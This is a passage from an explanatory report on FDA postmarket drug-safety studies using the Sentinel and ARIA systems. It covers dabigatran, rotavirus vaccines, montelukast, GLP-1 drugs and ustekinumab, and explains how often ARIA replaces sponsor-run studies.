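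- A simulation of June 2012 estimated that testing patients and adjusting their doses could reduce major bleeding by perhaps 30% to 40% compared with well-controlled warfarin, with little or no loss of protection against stroke.

In March 2012 the EMA asked a group of experts whether doctors should routinely test dabigatran's effect. Most voted against it, partly because they did not know which concentration to aim for. In its presentation to them, Boehringer left out the draft's suggested target range and used figures that made the variation look about 2.3-fold. The next year one employee warned colleagues that publishing the paper could make it "extremely difficult" to defend the lack of monitoring to health authorities.

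Boehringer replied that it had given regulators all the trial data and that the simulation did not reliably predict patient outcomes. It said the paper's authors had rejected the draft's ideas as they refined their work, and that the published emails had been selected to make the company look bad. It also called *The BMJ*'s article "biased" and "misleading", MDedge reported. Cohen found no legal duty to share internal analyses of this kind.

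The company had a fair scientific point, since the estimate of 30% to 40% came from a model and nobody had run a trial of dabigatran with adjusted doses. But Boehringer took the simulation seriously enough to consider basing a new marketing strategy on it, as well as an application to sell another dose in the United States. Regulators could have judged the simulation's weaknesses for themselves. They also had the trial data and could have done a similar analysis, but they would have needed to think of it and find the staff.

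Boehringer also cited the FDA's Medicare study in its defense, according to MDedge's *BI denies allegations about dabigatran*. That study was good evidence that fixed doses of dabigatran compared well with warfarin, but it was not evidence about whether adjusted doses would be even better.

Claims data could not have settled that question, and linked health records would have helped little. Dabigatran's label did not call for routine blood tests, and in the United States the most suitable test was available only for research, so few patients' records could contain a result. Boehringer had also decided in 2008 against developing a bedside test, because such a test would undermine the claim that patients needed no monitoring. Almost all the useful measurements therefore came from the company's trial. Paul Chin, a clinical pharmacologist in New Zealand, asked Boehringer for the measurements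 in 2011 and recalled being told they were confidential.

### Rotavirus vaccines and a blocked bowel

The first rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, was sold in the United States for about a year. Its maker withdrew it in 1999 because of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants vaccinated.

Because of RotaShield, the makers of the next two vaccines ran unusually large trials, each with more than 60,000 infants. In the trial of Merck's RotaTeq, six of 34,837 vaccinated infants and five of 34,788 infants on a placebo had intussusception within 42 days of a dose, according to the vaccine's label, *RotaTeq (Rotavirus Vaccine, Live, Oral, Pentavalent)* (2013). The relative risk was 1.6, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4. The FDA approved RotaTeq in 2006 and GlaxoSmithKline's Rotarix in 2008.

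American studies after approval, including one that covered 786,725 doses, found no significant increase in intussusception with RotaTeq. But researchers in Australia found signs of a risk with RotaTeq, and researchers in Mexico found a risk with Rotarix. The FDA began a larger study in 2010 because of such findings, according to *Risk of Intussusception after Rotavirus Vaccination* (Yih, 2014). The study used PRISM, the part of Mini-Sentinel that monitored vaccines.

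*Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* (Yih, Lieu and colleagues, 2013) examined records from 2004 to 2011 held by Aetna, HealthCore and Humana. The records covered nearly 1.3 million doses of RotaTeq, including 507,874 first doses, and about 103,000 doses of Rotarix. *The New England Journal of Medicine* published a shorter version in 2014.

Unlike the first dabigatran analysis, the rotavirus study checked its cases against medical charts. Diagnosis and procedure codes identified 343 possible cases of intussusception, and the researchers obtained charts for 267 of them. Specialists who did not know which infants had received the vaccine confirmed 124 of these (46%) under the strictest definition. Counting the other 143 could have hidden a small risk.

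### An estimate based on 11 cases

The main analysis was self-controlled, using only vaccinated infants and comparing the first days after a dose with the period three to six weeks after it. After the first dose of RotaTeq, there were five confirmed cases in days 1 to 7, three more in days 8 to 21, and three in days 22 to 42.

The first week had five cases in 7 days and the comparison period three in 21 days, so the daily rate was five times as high in the first week. This ratio underestimates the risk, because intussusception becomes more common as infants approach six months and the infants were older in the comparison period. After adjustment for age, the relative risk was 9.1 for the first week and 4.2 for the first three weeks.

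Yih and colleagues then calculated how many cases the vaccine had caused. If the risk is 4.2 times as high as usual, the share of cases due to the vaccine is 1 − 1/4.2, or about 76%. That gives 6.1 of the eight cases in the first three weeks. They divided this by the number of first doses, reduced to 78% to allow for the missing charts:

6.1 / (507,874 × 0.78) ≈ 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses

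The confidence interval ran from 0.2 to 3.2. The researchers found no significant increase after the second or third dose.

Because the result rested on so few cases, the researchers checked how easily it could change. Doctors who knew about a recent vaccination might have looked harder for intussusception, but this could have created a statistically significant result for the first week only if they had missed more than 70% of the cases in the comparison period. Adding less certain diagnoses reduced the first week's relative risk from 9.1 to 4.7, which was still significant. The increase was no longer significant when the researchers also added every case without a chart and changed the age adjustment, but that test probably counted many false cases.

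A second analysis compared the three weeks after vaccination with periods when infants had not recently received a dose, and found 1.2 extra cases per 100,000 first doses. Its agreement with the first analysis makes the finding more credible, although the two shared many of the same cases.

### Why Merck's trial could not find the risk

In Merck's trial, no vaccinated infant had intussusception within 42 days of the first dose. The upper limit for the rate, by the rule of three, was therefore 3 in 34,837, or about 8.6 per 100,000. The Sentinel study lowered the upper limit for the extra risk to 3.2 per 100,000 and showed that the extra risk was probably not zero.

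At RotaShield's rate, the vaccine would have caused about three to seven extra cases among the trial's vaccinated infants. At 1.5 per 100,000, it would have caused about half a case. The statistical power formula used earlier suggests that a trial would have needed roughly 600,000 infants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase in the first three weeks. Even a trial much larger than Merck's would probably have missed the harm.

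The Sentinel study's estimate of how much the vaccine multiplied the risk was less precise. The relative risk in the first week was 9.1, with a confidence interval from 2.2 to 39. The number of extra cases was more useful to parents and doctors.

In June 2013 the FDA required Merck to add the finding to RotaTeq's label, which then listed a risk of 1 to 1.5 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants. Even without the vaccine, about 34 in 100,000 American infants are hospitalized with the condition in their first year. In Merck's trial, the vaccine prevented about 400 rotavirus hospital stays per 100,000 infants, so the FDA had little reason to restrict its use because of the small added risk.

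The study could not settle the question for Rotarix, which far fewer infants had received. Only one confirmed case followed a first dose. The FDA had already changed the Rotarix label in September 2012, using the results from Mexico. A separate CDC-funded American study later estimated 5.3 extra cases per 100,000 infants who received both doses, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Monovalent rotavirus vaccine elevates intussusception risk*.

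### The four points of dependence

| | Dabigatran compared with warfarin | Dabigatran blood levels | Rotavirus vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who observed the harm or took the measurements? | Patients' own doctors and hospitals | Investigators in Boehringer's trial | Infants' own doctors and hospitals |
| Who passed the information on? | Insurers and Medicare | Boehringer, which shared the data but not all its analyses | Insurers, and the doctors and hospitals that supplied charts |
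| Who analyzed it? | The FDA, Medicare and their contractors | Boehringer's staff and academic researchers | Researchers from Harvard, the FDA and the insurers |
| Who paid and had control? | The FDA and Medicare | Boehringer | The FDA |

Boehringer and Merck had no direct part in the claims studies. The FDA itself made the mistake about gut bleeding, and a better analysis of independent data corrected it.

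The rotavirus study depended instead on doctors and hospitals for patients' charts. The researchers never saw the charts for 76 of the 343 possible cases. They could not find the doctor or hospital for 38 of these, the provider had no record of the patient for 12, and the provider refused to take part for 26.

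## Montelukast and GLP-1 drugs: psychiatric effects that claims record poorly

Insurance claims record psychiatric side effects less reliably than a blocked bowel or a major bleed, which usually sends the patient to a hospital that bills the insurer. A child who starts having nightmares, or an adult who begins to think about suicide, may never tell a doctor. This gap mattered for montelukast (Singulair), a drug for asthma and allergies, and for the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and weight loss. In both cases, the FDA received reports of psychiatric harm and a Sentinel study found no increase. Yet the FDA strengthened the warning on montelukast in 2020, and in 2026 it asked companies to remove the one on GLP-1 drugs.

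### The reports about montelukast

The FDA approved Merck's montelukast in 1998. In 2018 about 9.3 million Americans filled a prescription for it, 2.3 million of them under 17. BioSpace's *Merck’s Former Asthma Blockbuster Singulair Could Be Linked to Mental Health Problems* reports that Merck described the side effects as mostly mild at launch, and that critics later accused the company of playing down early signs of psychiatric harm.

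The FDA first announced in March 2008 that it was investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and mood changes in patients taking montelukast, and the drug's label has carried a warning about psychiatric events since 2009. Parents kept pressing for more, and at a 2014 meeting of the FDA's pediatric advisers, Jan Gilpin, a member of a parents' group, testified that her son had developed crippling anxiety on the drug and had said he wished he were dead. The agency had received 140 reports of serious events in children during the period under review, including four deaths, and most involved psychiatric or neurological symptoms (Contemporary Pediatrics' *Adverse effects of montelukast examined by FDA's Pediatric Advisory Committee*).

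In 2017 patient groups wrote to the FDA again. According to *Neuropsychiatric Events with the use of Montelukast in Pediatric Patients*, a presentation by an FDA reviewer (Clarridge, 2019), the groups argued that the effects were more common in children than the label suggested, and asked for a boxed warning and a patient leaflet. The Sentinel study of montelukast began in response to that letter.

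By then the reports formed a strong statistical signal. *Neuropsychiatric Adverse Events of Montelukast* calculated reporting odds ratios of 21.5 for suicidal thoughts and 8.2 for depression from FAERS reports for 2004 to 2018. This measure is similar to the proportional reporting ratio. But publicity had inflated the counts. Reports rose around the time of the FDA's first announcement in 2008, and the agency traced later increases to duplicates and reports from abroad.

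FDA reviewers also read all 82 reports of suicide. Most came from family members or social media. In 48, the reviewers could not assess the drug's role because the reports lacked basic facts, such as when the symptoms began, what other medicines the person took and whether the person had a history of mental illness. Many of the people in the other 34 reports had additional risk factors for suicide.

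### What the Sentinel study counted

Sansing-Foster (2019), in *Neuropsychiatric Adverse Events and Montelukast*, presented the Sentinel results to the FDA's advisers. The study used records from 2000 to 2015 from 17 data partners. It compared people starting montelukast with people starting inhaled corticosteroids, a common preventive treatment for asthma. All the patients had asthma, were at least six years old and had taken neither drug in the previous 183 days.

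The montelukast users were more likely to have a psychiatric history, so the researchers used propensity scores to match 457,377 of them with the same number of steroid users.

| Outcome | Events | Hazard ratio for montelukast (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay for depression | 647 | 1.06 (0.90 to 1.24) |
| Hospital stay for self-harm | 219 | 0.92 (0.69 to 1.21) |
| Self-harm, also using codes for the cause of an injury | 264 | 0.81 (0.63 to 1.05) |
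| Depression treated outside a hospital | 37,740 | 0.91 (0.89 to 0.93) |

The researchers could study suicides at only six data partners, with 49,800 patients in each group. Sansing-Foster reported two suicides among montelukast users and none among steroid users, while the FDA later reported two in each group. Either way, there were too few suicides to compare the groups.

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a 25% increase in hospital stays for depression, and the same chance of detecting a 46% increase in self-harm. The number of events and the average follow-up imply that about 3.8 patients per 1,000 person-years entered a hospital for depression. The upper limit of 1.24 therefore corresponds to up to roughly 0.9 extra stays per 1,000 person-years. Sansing-Foster told the advisers that the study could not rule out "a small to modest increase in risk".

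The lower rate of treated depression is also a reason for caution, because few people would expect an asthma drug to prevent depression. About 90% of the patients started treatment in 2008 or later, when the FDA had already publicized the concern, so some may have stopped montelukast at the first sign of low mood, before a doctor treated them for it. Inhaled steroids may also carry a psychiatric risk, which would make montelukast look safer by comparison. Either bias could also hide a small harm in the other rows of the table.

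### Why the FDA added a boxed warning

The advisers met on September 27, 2019, and heard 15 members of the public. They accepted that the Sentinel data seemed to show no association but were troubled by the families' accounts, according to the FDA's *Minutes of the Joint Meeting of the Pediatric Advisory Committee* (2019). They consistently supported a leaflet for patients but disagreed about a boxed warning, which some feared would scare people with uncontrolled asthma away from a drug they needed.

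In March 2020 the agency required both. It also advised doctors to prescribe montelukast for hay fever only when other allergy medicines had failed or the patient could not tolerate them. The FDA (2020) acknowledged that the new data on the risk were limited, and gave these reasons:

- Reports of serious events, including suicides, kept coming in. In some cases the symptoms went away after the patient stopped the drug.
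- Many doctors and families did not know about the risk, although the label had mentioned it for years.
- Other effective allergy drugs with long safety records were easy to get.
- Researchers had found montelukast in the brains of rats that took it by mouth, so a direct effect on the brain was possible.

The third reason concerns the balance between montelukast's benefits and its possible harms, not whether it causes psychiatric harm. Under the FDA's rules, a boxed warning is appropriate for a reaction so serious in proportion to the drug's benefit that prescribers must take it into account. A possible risk of suicide is harder to justify for relieving a runny nose than for preventing asthma attacks.

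The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen had made a similar argument at the meeting. Speaking for the group, Aladdin (2019) pointed out in *Testimony Before the FDA's Pediatric Advisory Committee* that a boxed warning does not require proof of causation, and urged the FDA to err on the side of caution while knowledge was incomplete.

Case reports also deserve extra weight when a study has not measured what people are reporting. Families described nightmares, aggression and hallucinations, but the Sentinel study counted treated depression, hospital stays and deaths. If montelukast gave 2 in every 1,000 children violent nightmares, and their parents stopped the drug without seeing a doctor, there would be 4,600 cases among 2.3 million children, and insurers would have no record of them.

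There are good arguments against letting reports outweigh a study that finds no link. Anxiety, depression and sleep problems are common in young people and come and go, so a symptom that fades after a child stops the drug might have faded anyway. Parents who have heard of a risk are more likely to notice and report it. A small survey that the FDA reviewed compared 84 children on montelukast with 84 on inhaled steroids. Parents described psychiatric problems nine times as often with montelukast, but the result was based on 12 events, and the researchers asked about them three years after treatment began. And if reports could always outweigh a study that finds no link, no study could ever clear a drug.

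It is probably better to ask how much harm each mistake would do. An unnecessary warning does little harm to hay fever patients, who can take other drugs. It could do real harm to people with asthma, and for them the FDA only asked doctors to weigh the risks and benefits. The reports were a sound basis for telling families what to watch for, but they are much weaker evidence that montelukast causes suicide.

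### Symptoms that doctors write down but do not bill for

The FDA later had the comparison repeated with better data. Jaffe, Berliner and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Clinical Notes to Assess Neuropsychiatric Events After Montelukast Initiation*, studied 109,076 asthma patients with linked insurance claims and electronic health records. They ran the analysis first with claims alone, then with the coded parts of the health records added, and finally with clinicians' notes, which a language-processing program had searched for mentions of symptoms.

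| | Claims only | Claims and coded health records | Claims, coded records and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with any psychiatric or sleep-related event | 46.5% | 50.7% | 67.4% |
| Patients with self-harm or suicidal thoughts | 3.9% | 4.6% | 8.9% |
| Patients with hallucinations | 0 | 0 | 3.2% |
| Hazard ratio for any event, montelukast compared with inhaled steroids (95% confidence interval) | 1.08 (1.05 to 1.11) | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.06) | 1.01 (1.00 to 1.03) |

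More than half of the patients with self-harm or suicidal thoughts were therefore missing from the claims-based analysis. Jaffe and colleagues suggest this is because clinicians enter codes to get paid, and the code names the main diagnosis. If a patient with depression mentions suicidal thoughts, the bill may list only depression. Milder symptoms that fit no diagnosis may appear only in the notes. Other symptoms never reach the notes because the patient tells nobody or stops taking the drug.

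The hazard ratio moved closer to 1 as the data improved, so the missing cases had not masked a large effect of montelukast. Hallucinations were somewhat more common with montelukast (3.5% compared with 3.0%), but confusion was less common (2.7% compared with 3.2%). Children aged 6 to 11 had a slightly higher risk of any event, with a hazard ratio of 1.05, and teenagers had a slightly lower risk.

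This is better evidence than the first Sentinel study, but the main outcome covered everything from insomnia to psychosis, and anxiety was the most common first event. A single mention in the notes counted as an event, and the study included patients with earlier psychiatric conditions, so some of the events were probably old problems. Like false diagnosis codes, these would pull the hazard ratio toward 1. A rare, severe reaction in a few susceptible children could go undetected among so many other cases. About 40% of the patients had no relevant notes.

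Other studies have given mixed results. Sweden's Karolinska Institute compared montelukast with long-acting beta-agonists, another type of asthma drug, in 74,291 children and adolescents. It found 310 psychiatric events among montelukast users and 566 in the larger comparison group (MIMS's *No real-world evidence of montelukast link to neuropsychiatric adverse events in kids*). HCPLive reported the hazard ratio as 0.99. *Meta-analysis of the relationship between montelukast use and neuropsychiatric events*, which pooled 18 randomized trials, also found no significant increase in such events over placebo.

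Paljarvi, Forton and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Neuropsychiatric Diagnoses After Montelukast Initiation*, examined the health records of about 155,000 patients with asthma or hay fever and found higher odds of anxiety and insomnia after starting montelukast. *The Impact of Montelukast Duration on the Risk of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* found no overall difference in children with asthma, but a 37.5% higher rate of tics. Because the study compared many disorders, the result for tics could easily be due to chance.

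Together, these studies make a large increase in common psychiatric disorders unlikely. They do not rule out that montelukast occasionally causes a severe reaction, as many of the families described.

### GLP-1 drugs and the reports of 2023

GLP-1 drugs imitate a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and reduces appetite. They include Novo Nordisk's liraglutide and semaglutide and Eli Lilly's tirzepatide. In July 2023 Iceland's medicines agency reported cases of suicidal thoughts and self-injury in people taking liraglutide or semaglutide (Hurtado, Robles and colleagues, 2024, *Association of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists with suicidal ideation and self-injury*). The European Medicines Agency began a review after about 150 reports, and the FDA opened its own the same month. A psychiatric effect was plausible because some brain cells respond to the hormone.

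Two GLP-1 drugs sold for weight loss, Saxenda (liraglutide) and Wegovy (semaglutide), already carried a warning about suicidal thoughts in the United States. Zepbound (tirzepatide) received a similar warning when the FDA approved it for weight loss later in 2023. The agency based these warnings on experience with older weight-loss medicines. Diabetes drugs with the same active ingredients had no such warning.

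The signal in the FDA's database was much weaker for GLP-1 drugs than for montelukast. In *Postmarket safety profile of suicide/self-injury for GLP-1 receptor agonist*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found 534 reports of suicide or self-injury from 2005 to mid-2023. The reporting odds ratio was 0.16, meaning that these events made up a far smaller share of reports for GLP-1 drugs than for other drugs. This is less reassuring than it looks, because patients on GLP-1 drugs report a great deal of nausea and vomiting, which lowers the share of every other event.

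In its interim statement of January 11, 2024, the FDA (2024) said its reviewers had found no clear relationship. The reports often contained little information, and the trials and observational studies examined so far showed no association. But there were so few cases that the agency could not "definitively rule out that a small risk may exist". It announced a pooled analysis of the clinical trials and a Sentinel study to investigate further.

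### The Sentinel study of self-harm

The FDA had already sent a first, purely descriptive query to six data partners in October 2023 (Sentinel Initiative, *Intentional Self-Harm Following Glucagon-Like Peptide 1 (GLP-1) Receptor Agonists Use*). The full study used data from 10 partners between October 2015 and September 2023. It compared 1,161,983 adults with type 2 diabetes who started a GLP-1 drug with 1,081,155 who started an SGLT2 inhibitor (FDA, 2026). *Association of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists with Intentional Self-Harm*, by Kuzucan, Tran and colleagues, describes a second comparison with 1,396,382 people who started DPP-4 inhibitors. The researchers weighted the patients by propensity score to make the groups similar, as in the blood thinner study.

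The FDA announced only that there was no increased risk. The Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* gives the figures. After adjustment, there were 1.13 cases of self-harm per 1,000 person-years with GLP-1 drugs and 1.22 with SGLT2 inhibitors, a hazard ratio of 0.93 (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.08). The hazard ratio for GLP-1 drugs compared with DPP-4 inhibitors was 0.94 (0.82 to 1.07).

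In a British study of patients with type 2 diabetes, suicidal thinking and behavior were, before adjustment, twice as common with GLP-1 drugs as with DPP-4 inhibitors and 60% more common than with SGLT2 inhibitors. Neither difference was significant after the researchers adjusted for confounding (Epocrates' *GLP-1 receptor agonists not tied to increased suicidality risk*).

The Sentinel result is precise, but it covers only self-harm that a clinician recognized and coded. Suppose a GLP-1 drug gave 1 in 1,000 users suicidal thoughts each year, and one in ten of those people harmed themselves and received a diagnosis code for it. That would add 0.1 cases per 1,000 person-years to a background rate of 1.22, an increase of about 8%, which is just within the confidence interval. The drug could therefore cause suicidal thoughts in 1,000 of every million users each year, and even a study of more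 than two million patients might not detect the effect.

Suicide deaths are even harder to study. *GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Use and Risk of Suicide Death* followed 298,553 people in Sweden and Denmark for an average of two and a half years and found 77 suicides among those taking GLP-1 drugs and 71 among those taking SGLT2 inhibitors. The hazard ratio was 1.25, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.88, so the study could not exclude an increase of nearly 90%. The possible increase is small in absolute terms, at most 0.16 extra deaths per 1,000 person-years.

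The Sentinel study's main comparison also left out many of the people most affected by the decision, because all its patients had diabetes and the warning appeared only on drugs for weight loss. The FDA found no increase among patients who had both diabetes and obesity. For people with obesity but no diabetes, it counted cases of self-harm but did not estimate the drugs' effect.

### Who ran the 91 trials

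The evidence for those people, and for suicidal thoughts in general, comes mainly from trials. The FDA combined 91 placebo-controlled trials of GLP-1 drugs, with 60,338 patients on a GLP-1 drug and 47,572 on a placebo. It found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behavior, or in anxiety, depression, irritability or psychosis.

FDA staff pooled the trials in what the Sentinel Initiative describes as an internal analysis "across GLP-1 RA drug development programs". A development program consists of the trials a company conducts to get its drug approved, so the sponsors almost certainly ran and paid for most or all of the 91 trials, though the FDA's announcement does not list the trials.

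The sponsors therefore influenced the evidence before the FDA analyzed it, by deciding whom to enroll and how investigators would ask about mood. According to *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*, a 2026 review, the trials often excluded people at high psychiatric risk, who might be the most vulnerable to such an effect. Random assignment and placebos gave the companies little opportunity to bias the comparison, but they could not make up for questions that investigators didn't ask or for patients missing from the trials.

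Sentinel partly compensates for this because its data include people with a history of mental illness, and no sponsor chose the patients or the outcome. The trials, in turn, recorded suicidal thoughts that claims would miss. Because the two sources have different weaknesses, their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

But outsiders cannot tell how small an increase in risk the trials rule out, because the FDA's announcement gives neither the number of cases nor a risk estimate. If 1 in 500 participants had suicidal thoughts, there would be about 216 cases, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 46% increase. If only 1 in 5,000 did, the trials could miss even a doubling of the risk.

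Researchers outside the agency would struggle to repeat the analysis. A team at NYU Langone, a New York medical center, identified 144 suitable trials of GLP-1 drugs. After searching every available source and contacting the investigators, the team could confirm that only 27 of them had recorded psychiatric outcomes, NYU Langone reported. The FDA could pool more than three times as many because it has access to sponsors' data, and everyone else has to trust its summary.

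### Why two null studies led to opposite decisions

On January 13, 2026, the FDA asked the companies to remove the suicide warning from Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound. KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels* reported that European labels carried no such warning and that Eli Lilly welcomed the agency's "careful consideration" of the issue.

The FDA's different decisions on GLP-1 drugs and montelukast are consistent, although each followed a Sentinel study that found no increase in self-harm. The montelukast reports included cases in which symptoms stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, while the FDA's reviewers found no clear relationship in the GLP-1 reports. The GLP-1 warning was originally based on experience with other medicines. The FDA also had placebo comparisons covering more than 100,000 participants in GLP-1 trials, but it cited no comparable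 analysis to support the montelukast warning.

The benefits also differed. Hay fever patients could switch to another drug and lose little, but a person with obesity who refused a GLP-1 drug because of an unfounded warning might give up a substantial benefit.

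## Ustekinumab: when the FDA's own study replaces the sponsor's

The FDA often approves a drug while it is still unsure about a particular risk. The 2007 Act lets it order the sponsor to study a serious risk after approval, but only if the agency cannot assess that risk with its own data. If it can, the FDA does the study without the sponsor, as it did with ustekinumab (Stelara), an antibody that Johnson & Johnson sells for Crohn's disease and several other immune disorders.

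### The sufficiency rule

The rule is in section 505(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It allows a postmarketing requirement (PMR) for three purposes, which the Sentinel Initiative lists as assessing a known serious risk, assessing signals of a serious risk, and identifying an unexpected one. Before ordering a study, the FDA must make a sufficiency determination:

1. Reviewers define the safety concern, usually as one product paired with one harm. Rivaroxaban and severe uterine bleeding is one concern, and apixaban and severe uterine bleeding is another.
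2. They consider whether adverse event reports could answer the question.
3. They consider whether ARIA could. It has to identify the right patients, the drug and a suitable comparison, the harm, and the other characteristics needed to adjust for confounding. Its standard programs also have to be able to do the analysis.
4. If ARIA fails on any of these, staff record the reason in a memo, and the FDA may order the sponsor to do the study.
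5. If ARIA is good enough, the FDA may not order the study and uses ARIA instead.

ARIA is defined narrowly for this purpose. Reviewers do not consider Sentinel's separate sources of health records or the possibility of checking patients' charts, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2023). A question that required chart review, as the rotavirus study did, would therefore count as one ARIA cannot answer.

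A finding of sufficiency makes the FDA more independent of the sponsor, which no longer chooses the comparison, hires the analysts or sees the results first. It also saves the sponsor the cost of a study, which the Sentinel Operations Center calls a key benefit for industry. The FDA becomes responsible for the work and any delay. A sponsor under a PMR must give the agency a timetable and report on its progress, but Sentinel's public page on ustekinumab lists no target date for the FDA's study.

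### Seven or eight years to an answer

Crohn's disease is a chronic inflammation of the digestive tract. Ustekinumab blocks two proteins, interleukin-12 and interleukin-23, that help drive the inflammation. Because it suppresses part of the immune system, it can also raise patients' risk of infection. The FDA approved it for psoriasis in 2009 and, on September 23, 2016, extended the approval to adults with Crohn's disease whom other treatments had not helped (FDA).

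After the clinical trials, the FDA was still unsure how much the drug increased the risk of serious infection in these patients. The agency decided it could use ARIA to answer the question, partly because Sentinel had developed and tested a way to identify serious infections from insurance claims.

It then had to wait for enough people to take the drug. In April 2021, four and a half years after the approval, Sentinel sent a first query to seven data partners. The query described ustekinumab's users up to March 2020 but did not compare their risk with anyone else's. Sentinel planned to keep monitoring use until there was enough data for a comparison.

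The main study, which Weissfeld, Iyer and Seo describe in *Clinical Pharmacology & Therapeutics*, used data from six data partners. It compared 15,490 adults with Crohn's disease who started ustekinumab with 51,503 who started infliximab, adalimumab or vedolizumab, three other antibodies for the same disease. The researchers weighted the patients by propensity score, as in the blood thinner study. Their main outcome was a serious infection or COVID-19.

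The Sentinel Initiative's *Stelara (Ustekinumab) & Serious Infection* describes a study meant to rule out a doubling of the risk of serious infection. Per 1,000 patient-years, 44.1 patients had an infection on ustekinumab and 51.6 on the comparison drugs. After adjustment, the hazard ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 0.96. The FDA concluded that the label's existing information about serious infections was adequate and took no action.

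This is strong evidence against a doubled risk. Doctors may have chosen ustekinumab for patients who differed in ways that insurance claims do not record, which could explain why its users had slightly fewer infections. But those differences would have had to cut the apparent risk by more than half to hide a doubling. The result was similar before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began, and whether or not patients had recently taken another advanced drug for bowel inflammation.

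The study does not show that ustekinumab is free of the risk, because the comparison drugs also act on the immune system, and infliximab and adalimumab carry boxed warnings about serious infections.

Researchers outside the FDA reached almost the same estimate. *Comparative Safety of Advanced Therapies for Crohn Disease* (Park, Ahuja and colleagues, 2026) compared several of the same drugs in 12,245 patients. The hazard ratio for serious infection with ustekinumab, compared with drugs of the same type as infliximab and adalimumab, was also 0.88. The confidence interval was 0.74 to 1.04, according to epocrates' *No major safety differences found among advanced Crohn's therapies* (2026). Infections were more common in that study, at 55 to 90 cases per 1,000 person-years depending on the drug, perhaps because the researchers defined them differently.

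It is unclear whether the FDA finished in 2023 or 2024, because the Sentinel Operations Center's 2025 report gives the first year in its summary and the second in a later chapter. The answer came about seven or eight years after the approval. The Sentinel Initiative advertises that ARIA analyses often take months rather than years. That may be true of the analysis itself, but the wait for patients took years.

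The wait was probably longer than needed to answer the main question. By the formula used earlier, detecting a doubled risk takes about 65 infections across two groups of equal size, or about 90 when their sizes differ as much as they did here. At the infection rates observed, about 500 patient-years on ustekinumab would have produced that group's portion of those infections. The study had about 17,000 patient-years on ustekinumab, with 747 infections.

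There were reasons to want more data. Weissfeld and colleagues also examined the major types of serious infection separately, and each type is rarer than serious infections overall. They too could exclude large increases. But the FDA could have published an early result on infections overall and refined it later.

The same question is still open for ulcerative colitis, another inflammatory bowel disease, for which the FDA approved ustekinumab in October 2019. Sentinel sent that analysis to six data partners on January 6, 2026, more than six years after the approval. The Sentinel Initiative's *Serious Infection Following Ustekinumab Use in Patients with Ulcerative Colitis* lists it as in progress. The FDA had also considered using ARIA to study cancer in these patients (Sentinel Initiative, 2022), but its later list of risks suitable for ARIA does not include cancer.

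### How often ARIA replaces a sponsor's study

By the end of 2024, the FDA had found ARIA sufficient for 26 serious risks of 11 drugs for which it would otherwise have considered a PMR. It had finished assessing 16 of these risks, according to the Sentinel Operations Center, but they concerned only four products:

| Product | Use | Risks assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Ablysinol (dehydrated alcohol) | Destroying a small area of thickened heart muscle | 8 |
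| Sinuva (mometasone implant) | Treating polyps in the nose | 5 |
| Annovera (vaginal ring) | Contraception | 2 |
| Stelara (ustekinumab) | Crohn's disease | 1 |

Half of the 16 entries therefore concern different outcomes of one specialized heart procedure, including death, heart failure and the need for a pacemaker. Ustekinumab has one entry, but it required the most demanding analysis. Weissfeld and colleagues describe it as the first ARIA study to use complex adjustment for confounding to help settle a concern raised during a drug's review. The other completed assessments presumably used simpler methods.

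The remaining ten risks were still under study, including lymphoma with three psoriasis drugs (Ilumya, Skyrizi and Tremfya) and kidney cancer with the diabetes drug canagliflozin. Seven of the 12 ARIA studies planned at a drug's approval had only reached the stage of monitoring how many people were taking the drug.

The best available comparison of ARIA with sponsors' studies covers 2016 to 2021. In those years the FDA considered a PMR for 187 safety concerns. It assigned 22 of them, or 12%, to ARIA and found ARIA insufficient for the other 165. The number of studies it ordered may differ from 165, because one study can cover several concerns and one concern can lead to two studies. But when the FDA finds ARIA insufficient before approval, it often issues a PMR, so sponsors remained responsible for most of this work.

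The share has probably fallen since then. The list had the same 11 drugs at the end of 2024 as three years earlier. The four risks added in that time all concerned Ablysinol and Sinuva, and reviewers noticed at least two of them only after the ARIA studies were under way. Over the same period, the FDA found ARIA insufficient for 125 concerns raised before approval. The 2025 report does not give the number of concerns for which the agency considered a PMR, so outsiders cannot calculate a figure comparable to the earlier 12%.

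The FDA also planned ARIA studies of 22 concerns about six other products without considering a PMR. Twenty of the concerns are heart attacks, strokes and blood clots with four related drugs for immune disorders. The other two are irregular heartbeats with tirzepatide (Mounjaro) and the use of an antifungal drug in pregnancy. None of these studies was complete by the end of 2024.

ARIA looks more useful when the count includes every kind of concern. The public record for 2016 to 2024 contains 579 concerns, and ARIA was insufficient for 333 of them (57.5%). Many of the others arose after approval, when the drug already had users and a report or study had pointed to a specific harm. This was true of 93 of the 133 concerns that the FDA took to ARIA between 2016 and 2021. However, the FDA generally documents insufficiency only when it issues a PMR, usually at approval, so the record may miss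 many questions about older drugs that ARIA could not have answered.

### Why ARIA falls short

The Sentinel Operations Center classified the reasons for the insufficiency findings of 2022 to 2024. Its figures leave out most concerns about pregnancy, and a single concern can appear in several rows:

| What ARIA lacked | Concerns affected | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Test results, vital signs and similar clinical data | 60 | Adding linked health records |
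| Codes that describe the condition well enough | 43 | Often none |
| A tested method of identifying the condition from codes | 25 | More validation studies |
| Information found only in doctors' notes | 25 | Software that extracts it |
| Long enough follow-up | 25 | Linking a patient's records across insurers |
| A connection to another source, such as cause-of-death data | 21 | Further links, at considerable cost |
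| Records of medicines bought without a prescription | 9 | Unlikely |
| Enough patients | 3 | None |

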